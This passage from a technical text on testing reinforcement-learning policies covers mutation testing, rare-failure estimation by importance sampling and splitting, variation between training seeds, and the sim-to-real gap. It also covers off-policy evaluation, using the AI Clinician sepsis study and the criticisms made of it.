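From these types, Thomas and colleagues derived 15 ways of planting a fault and automated eight of them in a tool called μPRL. To see whether a set of tests detects a fault, they train ten normal policies and ten faulty ones, in pairs that share the same random numbers. They run both policies in each pair on the tests and compare their failure counts using Fisher's exact test, a standard check for a difference between two proportions. If a normal policy fails 4 of 200 tests, the difference is significant at the 5% level if its faulty partner fails 14, but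 not if it fails 10. The tests "kill" the fault if they detect it in at least half of the pairs, excluding pairs in which the faulty policy did better.

μPRL drops a planted fault if even the original training situations reveal no difference between the faulty policy and its partner, because the fault then probably has no effect. It also drops faults so severe that the policy fails in more than 90% of the situations its partner passed, because any tests would catch them. The mutation score is the share of pairs in which the tests detect a fault, averaged over the remaining faults.

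A good collection of planted faults should give strong tests a clearly higher score than weak ones. Thomas and colleagues measure this as

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{score of strong tests} - \text{score of weak tests}}{\text{score of strong tests}} ,$$

so scores of 0.8 and 0.2 give a sensitivity of 0.75. They tried μPRL on CartPole, Lunar Lander, a parking task and a humanoid robot, with four training algorithms. It distinguished strong from weak tests, with a substantially higher sensitivity than RLMutation, an earlier tool. The fault types that were new in their list contributed much of the improvement.

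With five versions of each of the eight faults and ten policies per version, a tester may have to train 400 faulty policies to assess one set of tests. That is feasible for CartPole but not for a driving policy that takes weeks to train.

A high mutation score also shows only that the tests can detect a general decline in performance. A few hundred random tests would miss a fault that raised the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, though such a fault might matter a great deal in service. The eight automated faults are all wrong training settings, such as too few episodes or a badly chosen discount factor. Faults in the reward formula or the state depend on the task, so μPRL leaves them out. To check whether the tests would catch a vehicle that parks just short of its goal, the developers would have to write a faulty reward that produces this behavior and train a policy on it.

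## Estimating how often a policy fails

A guided search finds crashes quickly because it concentrates on dangerous situations, so a policy can crash far more often in these tests than in service. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated traffic to make an automated car crash. The car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 such tests but only about 1.6 of every 10 million in ordinary simulated traffic, so using the first figure as its failure rate would overstate the risk by a factor of about 20,000.

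To turn crashes into a failure rate, the tester has to know how often each situation occurs in service. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, call this the operational profile. If $O(x)$ is the probability of starting condition $x$ in service, and $f(x)$ is the probability that the policy fails from it, the failure rate is

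$$p = \sum_x O(x)\, f(x).$$

A policy's failure rate is its probability of failure on a random demand, a measure used in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. For the delivery vehicle, a demand is one mission, and the simulator's random arrangements of objects serve as the operational profile. If the real site has obstacles closer to the vehicle's route, the same policy will have a different failure rate there.

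### Counting failures in random runs

The simplest method is to draw $n$ missions at random from the profile and count the failures. If the missions are independent and none of them fails, the same calculation as for the gearbox inspections gives the number of runs needed to claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most some limit $p_0$:

$$(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{3}{p_0}.$$

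For the delivery vehicle's collision limit of 0.1, the formula gives 28.4, so 29 collision-free missions are enough. A limit of 0.0001 requires about 30,000.

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

A short test also rejects many good policies. A vehicle that collides in 5% of missions, half the permitted rate, has only a 23% chance of completing 29 missions without a collision. It is more likely to pass a longer test that allows a few failures.

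The tester must decide in advance how many runs to do and how many failures to allow. Suppose the plan requires 29 missions without a collision, but one occurs and the tester extends the test to 46 missions. Under this procedure, a vehicle whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass about 7% of the time instead of 5%. Repairing the policy after a failure and continuing the count is worse, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

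When failures do occur, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of failure rates that fit the count. In the comparison of fuzzers by Kang and colleagues, the MountainCar policy failed 11 of 1,000 random tests. The ends of the 95% interval are the rates $p_L$ and $p_U$ at which such a high or such a low count would have a probability of only 2.5%:

$$P(X \ge 11 \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le 11 \mid p_U) = 0.025.$$

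The result is 0.55% to 1.96%. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.45% to 1.75%, whose upper end is too low. With no failures, the shortcut gives a useless interval of zero width. A tester who needs only an upper limit can replace 2.5% with 5%, as in the zero-failure formula, which gives 1.8%. For the delivery vehicle, which collided in about 8% of the developers' 1,000 missions, the two-sided interval is about 6.4% to 9.9%, just within the vehicle's limit.

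### Why road and flight tests are not enough

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company that decides the harm of one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should release the car only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. Driving 100 million miles without an accident would show that the rate is below this limit with only 63% confidence, and reaching 95% confidence would take 300 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, each covering 100,000 miles a year, would need 30 years to drive that far.

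According to Feng and colleagues, an average American driver has about 1.9 crashes per million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would show that an automated car crashes no more often. But a car exactly as safe as the average driver would average about three crashes over that distance, so it would almost certainly fail the test. Feng and colleagues, citing Kalra and Paddock, say that validating a car takes hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

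The target is harder to verify in flight tests, because regulators expect catastrophic failures of a large passenger aircraft's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this through flight tests alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. The count would have to restart if the policy were retrained. Tests on real machines can't establish rates this low, but they are still necessary for finding problems that no simulator contains.

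### Importance sampling

A tester can run mostly dangerous missions and still get the correct failure rate by giving each failure less weight. This is importance sampling. The tester draws starting conditions from a proposal $q(x)$ instead of the operational profile $O(x)$, and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, c_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{O(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal gives some chance to every starting condition that occurs in service and can lead to a failure.

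Suppose 1% of the delivery vehicle's missions are difficult, with the obstacle close and directly ahead. The vehicle collides in a tenth of the difficult missions and never in the others, so its true collision rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 random missions, the tester would expect one collision. With a proposal that makes half of the missions difficult, the tester would expect 50. The raw collision rate is then 5%, but each collision has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, which is 0.1%. Its standard error is about 0.014 percentage points. Random testing would need about 53,000 missions to reach the same standard error.

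A proposal that misses some of the failures is dangerous. Suppose the vehicle also tends to fail when the goal is directly behind it, but a learned proposal wrongly classifies these missions as safe.

| Situation | Share in service | Share in the tests | Weight | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle close ahead | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 10% |
| Goal directly behind | 0.5% | 0.01% | 50 | 40% |
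| Anything else | 98.5% | 49.99% | 1.97 | 0% |

The true rate is now 0.3%. But in 1,000 tests, the tester has a 96% chance of seeing no collision of the second kind and reporting about 0.1%, with the same small standard error as before. If one such collision does occur, it adds five percentage points to the estimate. Over many repetitions the estimates average out to the true rate, but a tester who runs the experiment once will probably report a third of that rate, with no sign that anything is missing.

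Feng and colleagues saw this kind of underestimate in practice. In one version of their method, the traffic that was learning to provoke crashes also generated its own training data. The weighted estimate was too low, even though the car crashed increasingly often during training, which suggested the method was working. They fixed this by collecting the data with traffic whose behavior did not change during training.

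A common safeguard against a bad proposal is to draw some of the tests from the operational profile itself. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates rare errors of language models, does this to limit the weights. If a tenth of the delivery vehicle's tests come from the profile, no weight can exceed 10, so one unexpected collision can't distort the estimate as badly. But 1,000 tests would still miss the second weakness about 79% of the time, so the tester has to run enough tests to find failures that the proposal undersamples.

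Recent work on the reliability of engineered systems tries to build better proposal distributions. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several learned distributions and pushes them apart during training so that they don't all settle on the same kind of failure. The method needs no failures to start from, and its estimates were accurate and stable on a range of test problems. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) presents an estimator with an error guarantee for a finite number of runs. A tester would still need to try both methods on a trained policy of realistic size before relying on them.

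### Adaptive splitting

Another way to reach a rare failure is through a series of less rare events. The tester needs a number that shrinks as a run approaches failure, such as the robustness margin of a distance rule. In outline, adaptive splitting works as follows:

1. Run 1,000 random missions and find the margin that the closest 10% fall below.
2. Restart those missions from the moment they crossed that margin, with new random events, until there are again 1,000 runs.
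3. Find the margin that the closest 10% of the new runs fall below, and restart from there.
4. Stop when failures are common, and multiply the shares from all the rounds.

If each of the first three rounds keeps 10% of its runs and 20% of the runs in the fourth round end in a collision, the estimate is $0.1^3 \times 0.2$, or 0.0002. At best, these 4,000 runs give an estimate as precise as about 160,000 random missions would. In practice the estimate is less precise, because many of the later runs share the same beginning.

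The simulator must be able to save and restore states, and the later part of each run must be partly random. Otherwise, the tester has to change the starting states slightly instead, a variant called subset simulation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines this idea with importance sampling and reports accurate estimates for failure probabilities from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-5}$ in its numerical examples.

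Splitting works badly if the margin doesn't shrink until just before a failure. A vehicle that suddenly accelerates from a safe distance may have a comfortable margin until the last second, so the early rounds would discard the missions that lead to this failure.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to estimate failure rates so low that there were hardly any failures to learn from. They therefore trained a neural network on the failures of earlier versions of the agent, saved during training, which fail more often and often in similar situations. The network predicts $f(x)$, the probability of failure from each starting condition $x$.

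They show that the most efficient proposal is

$$q(x) \propto \sqrt{f(x)}\; O(x).$$

Relative to its frequency in service, a starting condition with a 4% chance of failure should therefore appear in the tests twice as often as one with a 1% chance. The program draws starting conditions from the profile, accepts each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and runs the simulator only on those it accepts. This is efficient because drawing a condition takes almost no computation compared with simulating an episode.

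The experiments used a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The first two rows of the table are medians over five agents.

| Episodes needed | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
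| To estimate the failure rate with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor cut the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of about 200 for the car and 3,100 for the humanoid, but it cut the number needed to estimate the failure rate by only about 14 and 34. The gain is smaller because an estimate has to account for every weakness, while a search needs to find only one. The estimates are also rough, since Uesato and colleagues required only that they fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. For a humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes, any estimate between once in 37,000 and once in 330,000 would count as successful.

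Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 episodes, and a tester who ran that many random tests could easily see no falls. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training, random testing found no failures in 36 of them and so could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, they chose an agent more than three times as reliable.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in similar ways to the final one. Replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training was usually better than random testing, but for one humanoid agent it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those cases. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator will often be too low if the predictor underestimates the probability of some failures. They suggest running random tests alongside it and using the random estimate whenever those tests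 find at least several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

They did not try splitting or similar methods, arguing that these work poorly when each run gives only a pass or a fail. That is true of the signal they chose, but a tester could instead measure how close each run came to failing. The humanoid failed when its head dropped below a certain height and the car failed when it touched a wall, so the tester could use the head's height and the car's distance from the wall.

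### Accelerated testing of automated cars

A predictor that uses only starting conditions is not enough for a car in traffic, because the danger also depends on what other drivers do during the journey. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a network that sets, at each time step of the simulation, the probability that the most threatening nearby vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. All other vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic.

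Every decision by the traffic then contributes to the weight of the test. If $u_k$ is the traffic's manoeuvre at step $k$ and $s_k$ is the situation, the weight is

$$w = \prod_{k} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)},$$

where $P$ is the probability in ordinary traffic and $q$ the probability in the test. A product of hundreds of factors could vary enormously from test to test. Most factors here equal 1, because the traffic behaves normally except at a few critical moments.

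Critical moments are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning could not learn from them. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uncritical steps from the training data, about 99.8% of all steps in the basic two-lane highway experiment. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million 400-metre drives in ordinary simulated traffic and about 91,000 in the trained traffic, or 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips on a three-lane highway, the number fell from 1.7 million to 1,800.

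The crash rates estimated from trained and ordinary traffic agreed to within the uncertainty of the ordinary simulation. That simulation produced only about 37 crashes in 234 million drives, so its crash rate is uncertain by roughly a third. If the trained traffic failed to produce a rare type of crash, the omission could go unnoticed in this comparison.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while its software reacted to simulated vehicles. They reached the same 30% precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They estimated that ordinary traffic would require more than 20 million tests on each track, which is too many to drive as a check on the result. The experiments show that a physical test can include rare situations, but the estimated crash rate depends heavily on the traffic model and on whether the trained traffic covered every important type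 of crash.

### Differences between training runs

All these methods estimate the failure rate of one frozen policy. Running more tests on that policy doesn't show how much policies from the same training procedure differ. Training involves chance, for example in the network's initial weights and the situations the agent meets. A number called the random seed determines these chance events, so developers can train a different policy just by changing the seed.

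*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) warned that averages over a few seeds can be misleading, and newer results confirm that differences between seeds can be large. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents trained in the same way to reach assigned goals succeeded between about 26% and 67% of the time, depending on the seed. Success rates in training were poor predictors of success rates in evaluation. One policy succeeded 46% of the time in training and 53% in evaluation, while another succeeded 39% and 67% of the time.

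Researchers at Simula, a laboratory in Oslo, have studied this variation. The Breakout policies that Betten and colleagues trained with one algorithm had average returns from about 350 to 750 and failed in largely different situations. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to imitate an optimal taxi driver. Because this was supervised learning, every network had the same data, and only the seed differed. A model checker calculated exactly how each network would behave. Of the 100, 82 behaved identically and always completed the required five jobs, while the other 18 did not always finish.

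Gross and colleagues then tested five of the 82 identical policies on a longer shift of seven jobs. Their probabilities of finishing were 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. So even an exact proof that policies behave identically under the tested conditions did not carry over to slightly different ones. Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation, since each agent also collects its own data. According to Simula's *Unlocking the black box*, Betten is now mapping the outcomes that different seeds produce.

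To measure the variation between policies, a tester has to subtract the chance variation in the tests themselves. If each policy gets $n$ test missions, then approximately

$$\text{observed variance} = \text{variance between policies} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

With a 60% success rate and 100 missions per policy, random variation between missions alone gives the measured success rate a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. Ten policies whose measured rates vary by that much may all be equally good.

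*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) made this separation on a real robot arm by testing the same trained policies twice. For one type of policy, the four seeds differed no more than chance would explain. For another, SmolVLA, the seeds succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10 trials after training on 50 demonstrations. The paper concludes that these seeds really differed, mainly in whether the arm started to move. Both types learned from human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

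Comparing two training procedures can require many seeds. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ in average success 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, each procedure needs about

$$n = 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

training runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, found a $\sigma$ of about 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points then takes 16 seeds per procedure, and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

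The evidence needed depends on whether the developers will retrain the policy. If they will install one frozen policy, they need to test only that policy. If they plan to retrain it every month without repeating the full test, they need evidence about the training procedure, and each training run counts as a single observation. By the zero-failure formula, 29 separately trained policies would all have to meet the safety limit to support a claim that at least 90% of future ones will. Training and testing that many policies is feasible for small games but hardly for a driving policy.

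Choosing the best of several policies also requires a new test. If 20 policies each collide in 10% of missions, there is a 62% chance that at least one will complete 29 missions without a collision. The developers would naturally pick that policy, even though its clean record was due to luck.

### The simulation gap

A failure rate measured in a simulator applies to the real machine only if the two behave alike. One way to include the difference in the estimate is to use the total variation distance between the trajectories in simulation and in reality:

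$$\varepsilon = \sup_A \bigl|P_{\text{real}}(A) - P_{\text{sim}}(A)\bigr| .$$

Here $A$ can be any set of trajectories, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible difference in probability. The trajectories that end in failure are one such set, so

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + \varepsilon .$$

If 30,000 simulated missions without a collision support a limit of 0.0001 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the limit for the real vehicle is 0.0101. Ten times as many simulated missions would lower it only to about 0.01001. Once the statistical uncertainty is well below $\varepsilon$, the tester gains more from improving the simulator or collecting real data than from running more simulations.

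The tester could try to calculate $\varepsilon$ from single steps. If the real and simulated distributions of the next state differ by at most $\delta$ for every state and action, and the starting conditions match, then over $T$ steps

$$\varepsilon \le 1 - (1-\delta)^T \le T\delta .$$

For a 250-step mission, a $\delta$ of 0.0001 allows an $\varepsilon$ of 0.025. To get $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, the simulator would have to be accurate to about 4 parts in 10 million at every step, including in states the real vehicle has never visited.

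Measuring $\varepsilon$ directly from whole missions is no easier, because total variation distance ignores how close two trajectories are. If a simulated vehicle always stops 1 metre from the obstacle and the real one always stops at 1.001 metres, $\varepsilon$ is 1 even though the difference is harmless, and the bound still holds but is too loose to be useful.

A more practical approach allows for small deviations. Suppose the tester can match simulated missions with real ones so that, except with probability $\eta$, the smallest distance to the obstacle differs by at most 10 cm. A real collision then means that the simulated vehicle came within 10 cm, unless the mission was one of the exceptions, so

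$$p_{\text{real}} \le P_{\text{sim}}(\text{distance} \le 10\text{ cm}) + \eta .$$

If the simulated vehicle comes that close in 3% of missions and $\eta$ is 1%, the real collision rate is at most 4%. This version tolerates small errors in friction or sensor readings, and the tester can compute the first term from the simulator alone.

Estimating the last term still requires real missions. A wheel might jam once in 10,000 missions in reality and never in the simulator, and 300 real missions would probably not reveal it. Even if nothing unexpected happens in those missions, the tester can't show that $\eta$ is below about 1%. The same limit applies to $\varepsilon$, so the number of road or flight tests limits what a tester can claim even when nearly all the testing takes place in simulation. If the tester establishes the simulated rate and the gap at 95% confidence each, the combined claim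 may have only 90% confidence.

The gap also depends on the policy, because different policies use different parts of the simulator. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robots that learned in simulation to insert a peg into a hole. With some random seeds, the robot learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it. This worked in the simulator but tended to fail on the real robot, where the timing and the gripper were less exact. Measuring the gap with a more cautious policy would have underestimated it for this one.

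To choose between seeds, the researchers added random errors to the robot's actions in simulation and picked the policy that still succeeded most often. They report that this test correlated well with performance on the real robot. It is an easy way to reject fragile policies before risking hardware on them, but it only ranks the policies, without estimating $\varepsilon$.

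## Evaluating a policy from recorded data

Off-policy evaluation uses records of past decisions and their outcomes to estimate how a different policy would have performed. It is useful when testers can neither try the policy in practice nor trust a simulator. The most studied example is the treatment of sepsis, in which the body reacts so badly to an infection that its organs begin to fail. Doctors in intensive care support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), and they differ widely in how much of each they give. Trying an unproven policy on these patients would be unethical, and no simulator reproduces them accurately enough to test it on instead, but hospitals have records of what doctors did and which patients survived.

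### From records to an estimate

The tester starts with logs of the sequence of states, actions and rewards for each patient. A state might hold the vital signs and laboratory results from one four-hour period, and an action the doses the patient received in it. The tester also needs the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, the probability that the doctors chose each action in each state. The logs don't include these probabilities, so the tester has to estimate them, for instance by counting how often similar patients received each dose. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, warns that the quality of the evaluation depends critically on this estimate.

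Each patient then receives a weight, as in importance sampling with a simulator, except that here the tester can't choose the proposal. If $\pi_e$ is the new policy, the weight of a patient with $T$ decisions and the resulting estimate for $n$ patients are

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_{t-1})}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_{t-1})}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i ,$$

where $G_i$ is the patient's return. A patient whose doctors acted much as the new policy would counts for more, and one whose doctors acted differently counts for less. The estimate is correct on average if the probabilities in $\pi_b$ are right, the recorded states include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and the doctors sometimes took every action the new policy might take.

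Testers often use the bootstrap to compute a confidence interval. They draw $n$ patients from the log with replacement, recompute the estimate, repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap only resamples patients who are in the log, so if the few patients with large weights all happened to survive, nearly every resample will show excellent survival and the interval will be far too narrow.

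### Twenty decisions in a row

Suppose the doctors chose between two actions with probability 0.5 each, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Each decision multiplies a patient's weight by 1.8 if the doctor chose the action the new policy prefers, and by 0.2 otherwise. After 20 decisions, a patient who always received the preferred action has a weight of $1.8^{20}$, or about 127,000, while one who received it ten times has a weight of about 0.00004.

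The effective sample size measures how much information remains:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb E[w^2]} .$$

Here each decision contributes a factor of $0.5 \times 1.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 1.64$ to $\mathbb E[w^2]$.

| Decisions per patient | Largest possible weight | Factor by which the sample shrinks | Effective sample from 10,000 patients |
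|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.64 | 6,100 |
| 5 | 19 | 12 | 840 |
| 10 | 357 | 141 | 71 |
| 20 | 127,000 | 19,800 | 0.5 |

A computed effective sample size can never fall below 1, so a tester with 10,000 patients would see a small number rather than the 0.5 in the last row, and might not realise how much is missing from the log. Under the new policy, 39% of patients would receive the preferred action at least 19 times out of 20. The chance that the log contains even one such patient is about 18%.

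### Estimators that use the data better

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns. This introduces some bias, which disappears as the log grows, but the estimate usually varies much less.

Per-step weighting multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later decisions can't affect that reward. This helps with diabetes, where there can be a reward for each glucose reading. It doesn't help with sepsis if the only reward is for survival at the end, because that reward is still multiplied by the ratios from every step.

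A fitted value model doesn't need weights. The tester uses the log to model how patients respond to each action, then computes the new policy's value from that model. The estimate has low variance, but its accuracy depends on the model, which has to be right about treatments that the doctors rarely gave.

The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's prediction and corrects it with weighted errors. For a single decision it is

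$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat v(s) + \frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}\,\bigl(r - \hat q(s, a)\bigr),$$

averaged over patients, where $\hat q(s,a)$ is the predicted reward for action $a$ and $\hat v(s)$ is the predicted value of the new policy. Over many decisions, the same correction applies at each step, with the estimate for the remaining steps added to $r$. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of treated patients survive. Doctors treated 50 of 100 similar patients, and 35 of the 50 survived. For a policy that treats everyone, the correction is $2 \times (35 - 40)/100$, or −0.1, and the estimate is 70%, which agrees with the data.

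The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the behaviour policy is right. A single estimate can still be far off when few patients match. If the doctors had treated only two of the 100 patients, those two would each have a weight of 50, and the estimate would be 100% if both survived and 50% if one did.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) compared these estimators on 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from Boston. They set a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.95. The unweighted estimates lay many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. The fitted model gave a stable estimate of about 70, which was far too high, since with an average stay of 13 periods an estimate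 of 50 would already mean that every patient survived. The weighted doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy, but it was partly inflated by the model's overestimate. The policy's advantage disappeared under weighted per-step importance sampling, which used no model.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, 80% of them for training. They sorted each four-hour period into one of 750 states with k-means, and defined 25 actions by combining five dose levels for each of the two treatments. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, dropped transitions seen fewer than five times, and computed the policy with the best expected survival in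 the resulting model.

Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the AI policy using weighted importance sampling with bootstrap intervals. They built 500 models, kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. They concluded that the AI's choices were on average "reliably higher" in value than those of human clinicians. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI's suggestions. They said that the work needed prospective trials, but Wighton wrote in the university's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, that the system "was found to predict the best treatment strategy for patients".

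The 84.5 looks doubtful. With rewards of +100 and −100, it implies that no more than about 8% of patients would die, and probably fewer once discounting is included. In the test hospitals, 16.4% died. A change of doses that at least halved deaths would be extraordinary, given that, according to the paper, attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had all failed for 10 to 15 years.

The result also depended on the estimated behaviour policy. When Komorowski and colleagues held the AI policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy from 500 different clusterings, the AI's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound only 66.4% of the time.

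If a policy always takes its suggested action, any patient whose doctors did something else even once gets a weight of zero. The evaluation therefore assumed that the AI takes its suggested action 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. This gives every patient some weight but adds hardly any information, because each step where the doctors took a different action, one they choose 20% of the time, multiplies the patient's weight by about 0.002.

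### Criticisms and replies

Some of the strongest criticism came before the paper, from a group that included three of its authors. Gottesman and colleagues studied a learned policy much like the AI Clinician, with 750 states and 25 actions. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients were also unusual, staying for 3.7 periods on average, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. Matches are rare because the doctors must agree with the policy at every step. If they agree 70% of the time at each step, only about 1% of patients will match it through 13 steps.

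The same study found that a policy of never treating anyone seemed to outperform all the others under weighted per-step importance sampling. Only patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors match this policy, and the patients doctors leave untreated are less ill.

Illness severity also confounded the comparison of doses with mortality. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose the learned policy suggested. The curve was U-shaped with its lowest point at zero, which seems to favour the policy, but they got a similar curve when they replaced the policy's suggestions with random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most suggested doses are small on the scale of the plot, so a large gap mainly indicates a very sick patient.

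Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a chart in the AI Clinician paper showed the zero-drug policy beating the doctors in most of the 500 models. They also built their own version of the AI Clinician, which in one example gave no treatment to a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours. They objected to the four-hour periods as well, because a patient's pressure can collapse and recover after a vasopressor within one period. The record then shows a normal average pressure together with the drug, so a policy may learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

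Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the re-creation proved little about their system. The re-creation used one-hour periods and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Their reply is a fair answer to the example of the untreated patient, but it doesn't affect the argument about the zero-drug policy, which rests on the original results.

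On that point, they explained that the weighting evaluates the zero-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI policy benefits in the same way, since it gives more vasopressors than the doctors did. This rules out a bias towards untreated patients, but not towards other unusual patients, such as those with short stays. In their explanation, they also concede that this estimator can rank an obviously dangerous policy above the doctors, which is the most important point for a tester.

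The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the suggested action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, the AI recommended actions that doctors had rarely chosen. A simulation with the fitted model produced a mortality of 22.47%, compared with the doctors' 22.5%. Because the simulation followed the doctors' policy, it provides little evidence of the model's accuracy where the AI would act differently. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the four-hour periods were coarse and that the bootstrap intervals might be biased, and described the system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

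### Later studies

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a different model, which recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted mortality among similar past patients. On 6,928 held-out patients, its policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' under weighted importance sampling (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients whose viable treatments varied widely, it scored 1.43 points lower than the doctors'. The interval for that difference included zero, but the drop relative to other patients was statistically significant.

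They then gave 228 critical care physicians short written descriptions of six complex cases. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. The model's recommendation was optimal in 31.8% of decisions, while physicians without AI advice chose an optimal treatment in 47.1%. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3%, often by picking one close to a poor suggestion instead of accepting it, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The experts' ratings are opinions and no patient was treated, so the study did not measure survival. Still, the overall estimate from the records would not have shown a tester that the model was weak on the hard cases, where doctors most need help.

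According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a trial listing, researchers first ran the AI Clinician in "shadow mode", showing its output to off-duty clinicians to check its safety on current patients in Britain. A second study, XP2, was to run the system in real time in four intensive care units. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* lists the study's questions for clinicians, such as whether they would intervene if the suggested dose were about to be given automatically. Both studies are sensible checks for dangerous advice, but neither was designed to test whether the system helps patients live longer. In June 2026 the registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2* still listed the study's status as unknown, with 64 planned participants and no update since February 2023.

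Work on other sepsis policies has used more varied records. *ABC'S of AI*, a commentary on a vasopressin study called OVISS, praises the study's use of three outside datasets and extensive sensitivity tests, but notes a significant gap between the model's policy and what clinicians did. Such a gap can also make the evaluation less reliable, because fewer patients were treated as the policy recommends.

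### What the records leave out

If doctors never gave a certain dose in a certain state, the log has no information about its effect there. Data on rarely used treatments are almost as uninformative. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a suggestion by Jeter and colleagues that common treatments for very ill patients have consistently low rewards, while rare ones may have high but noisy estimates. Suppose 24 treatments each have a 50% survival rate and doctors tried each on five patients. The chance that all five patients survived on at least one treatment is 53%, and a policy that maximises estimated survival will then choose such a treatment.

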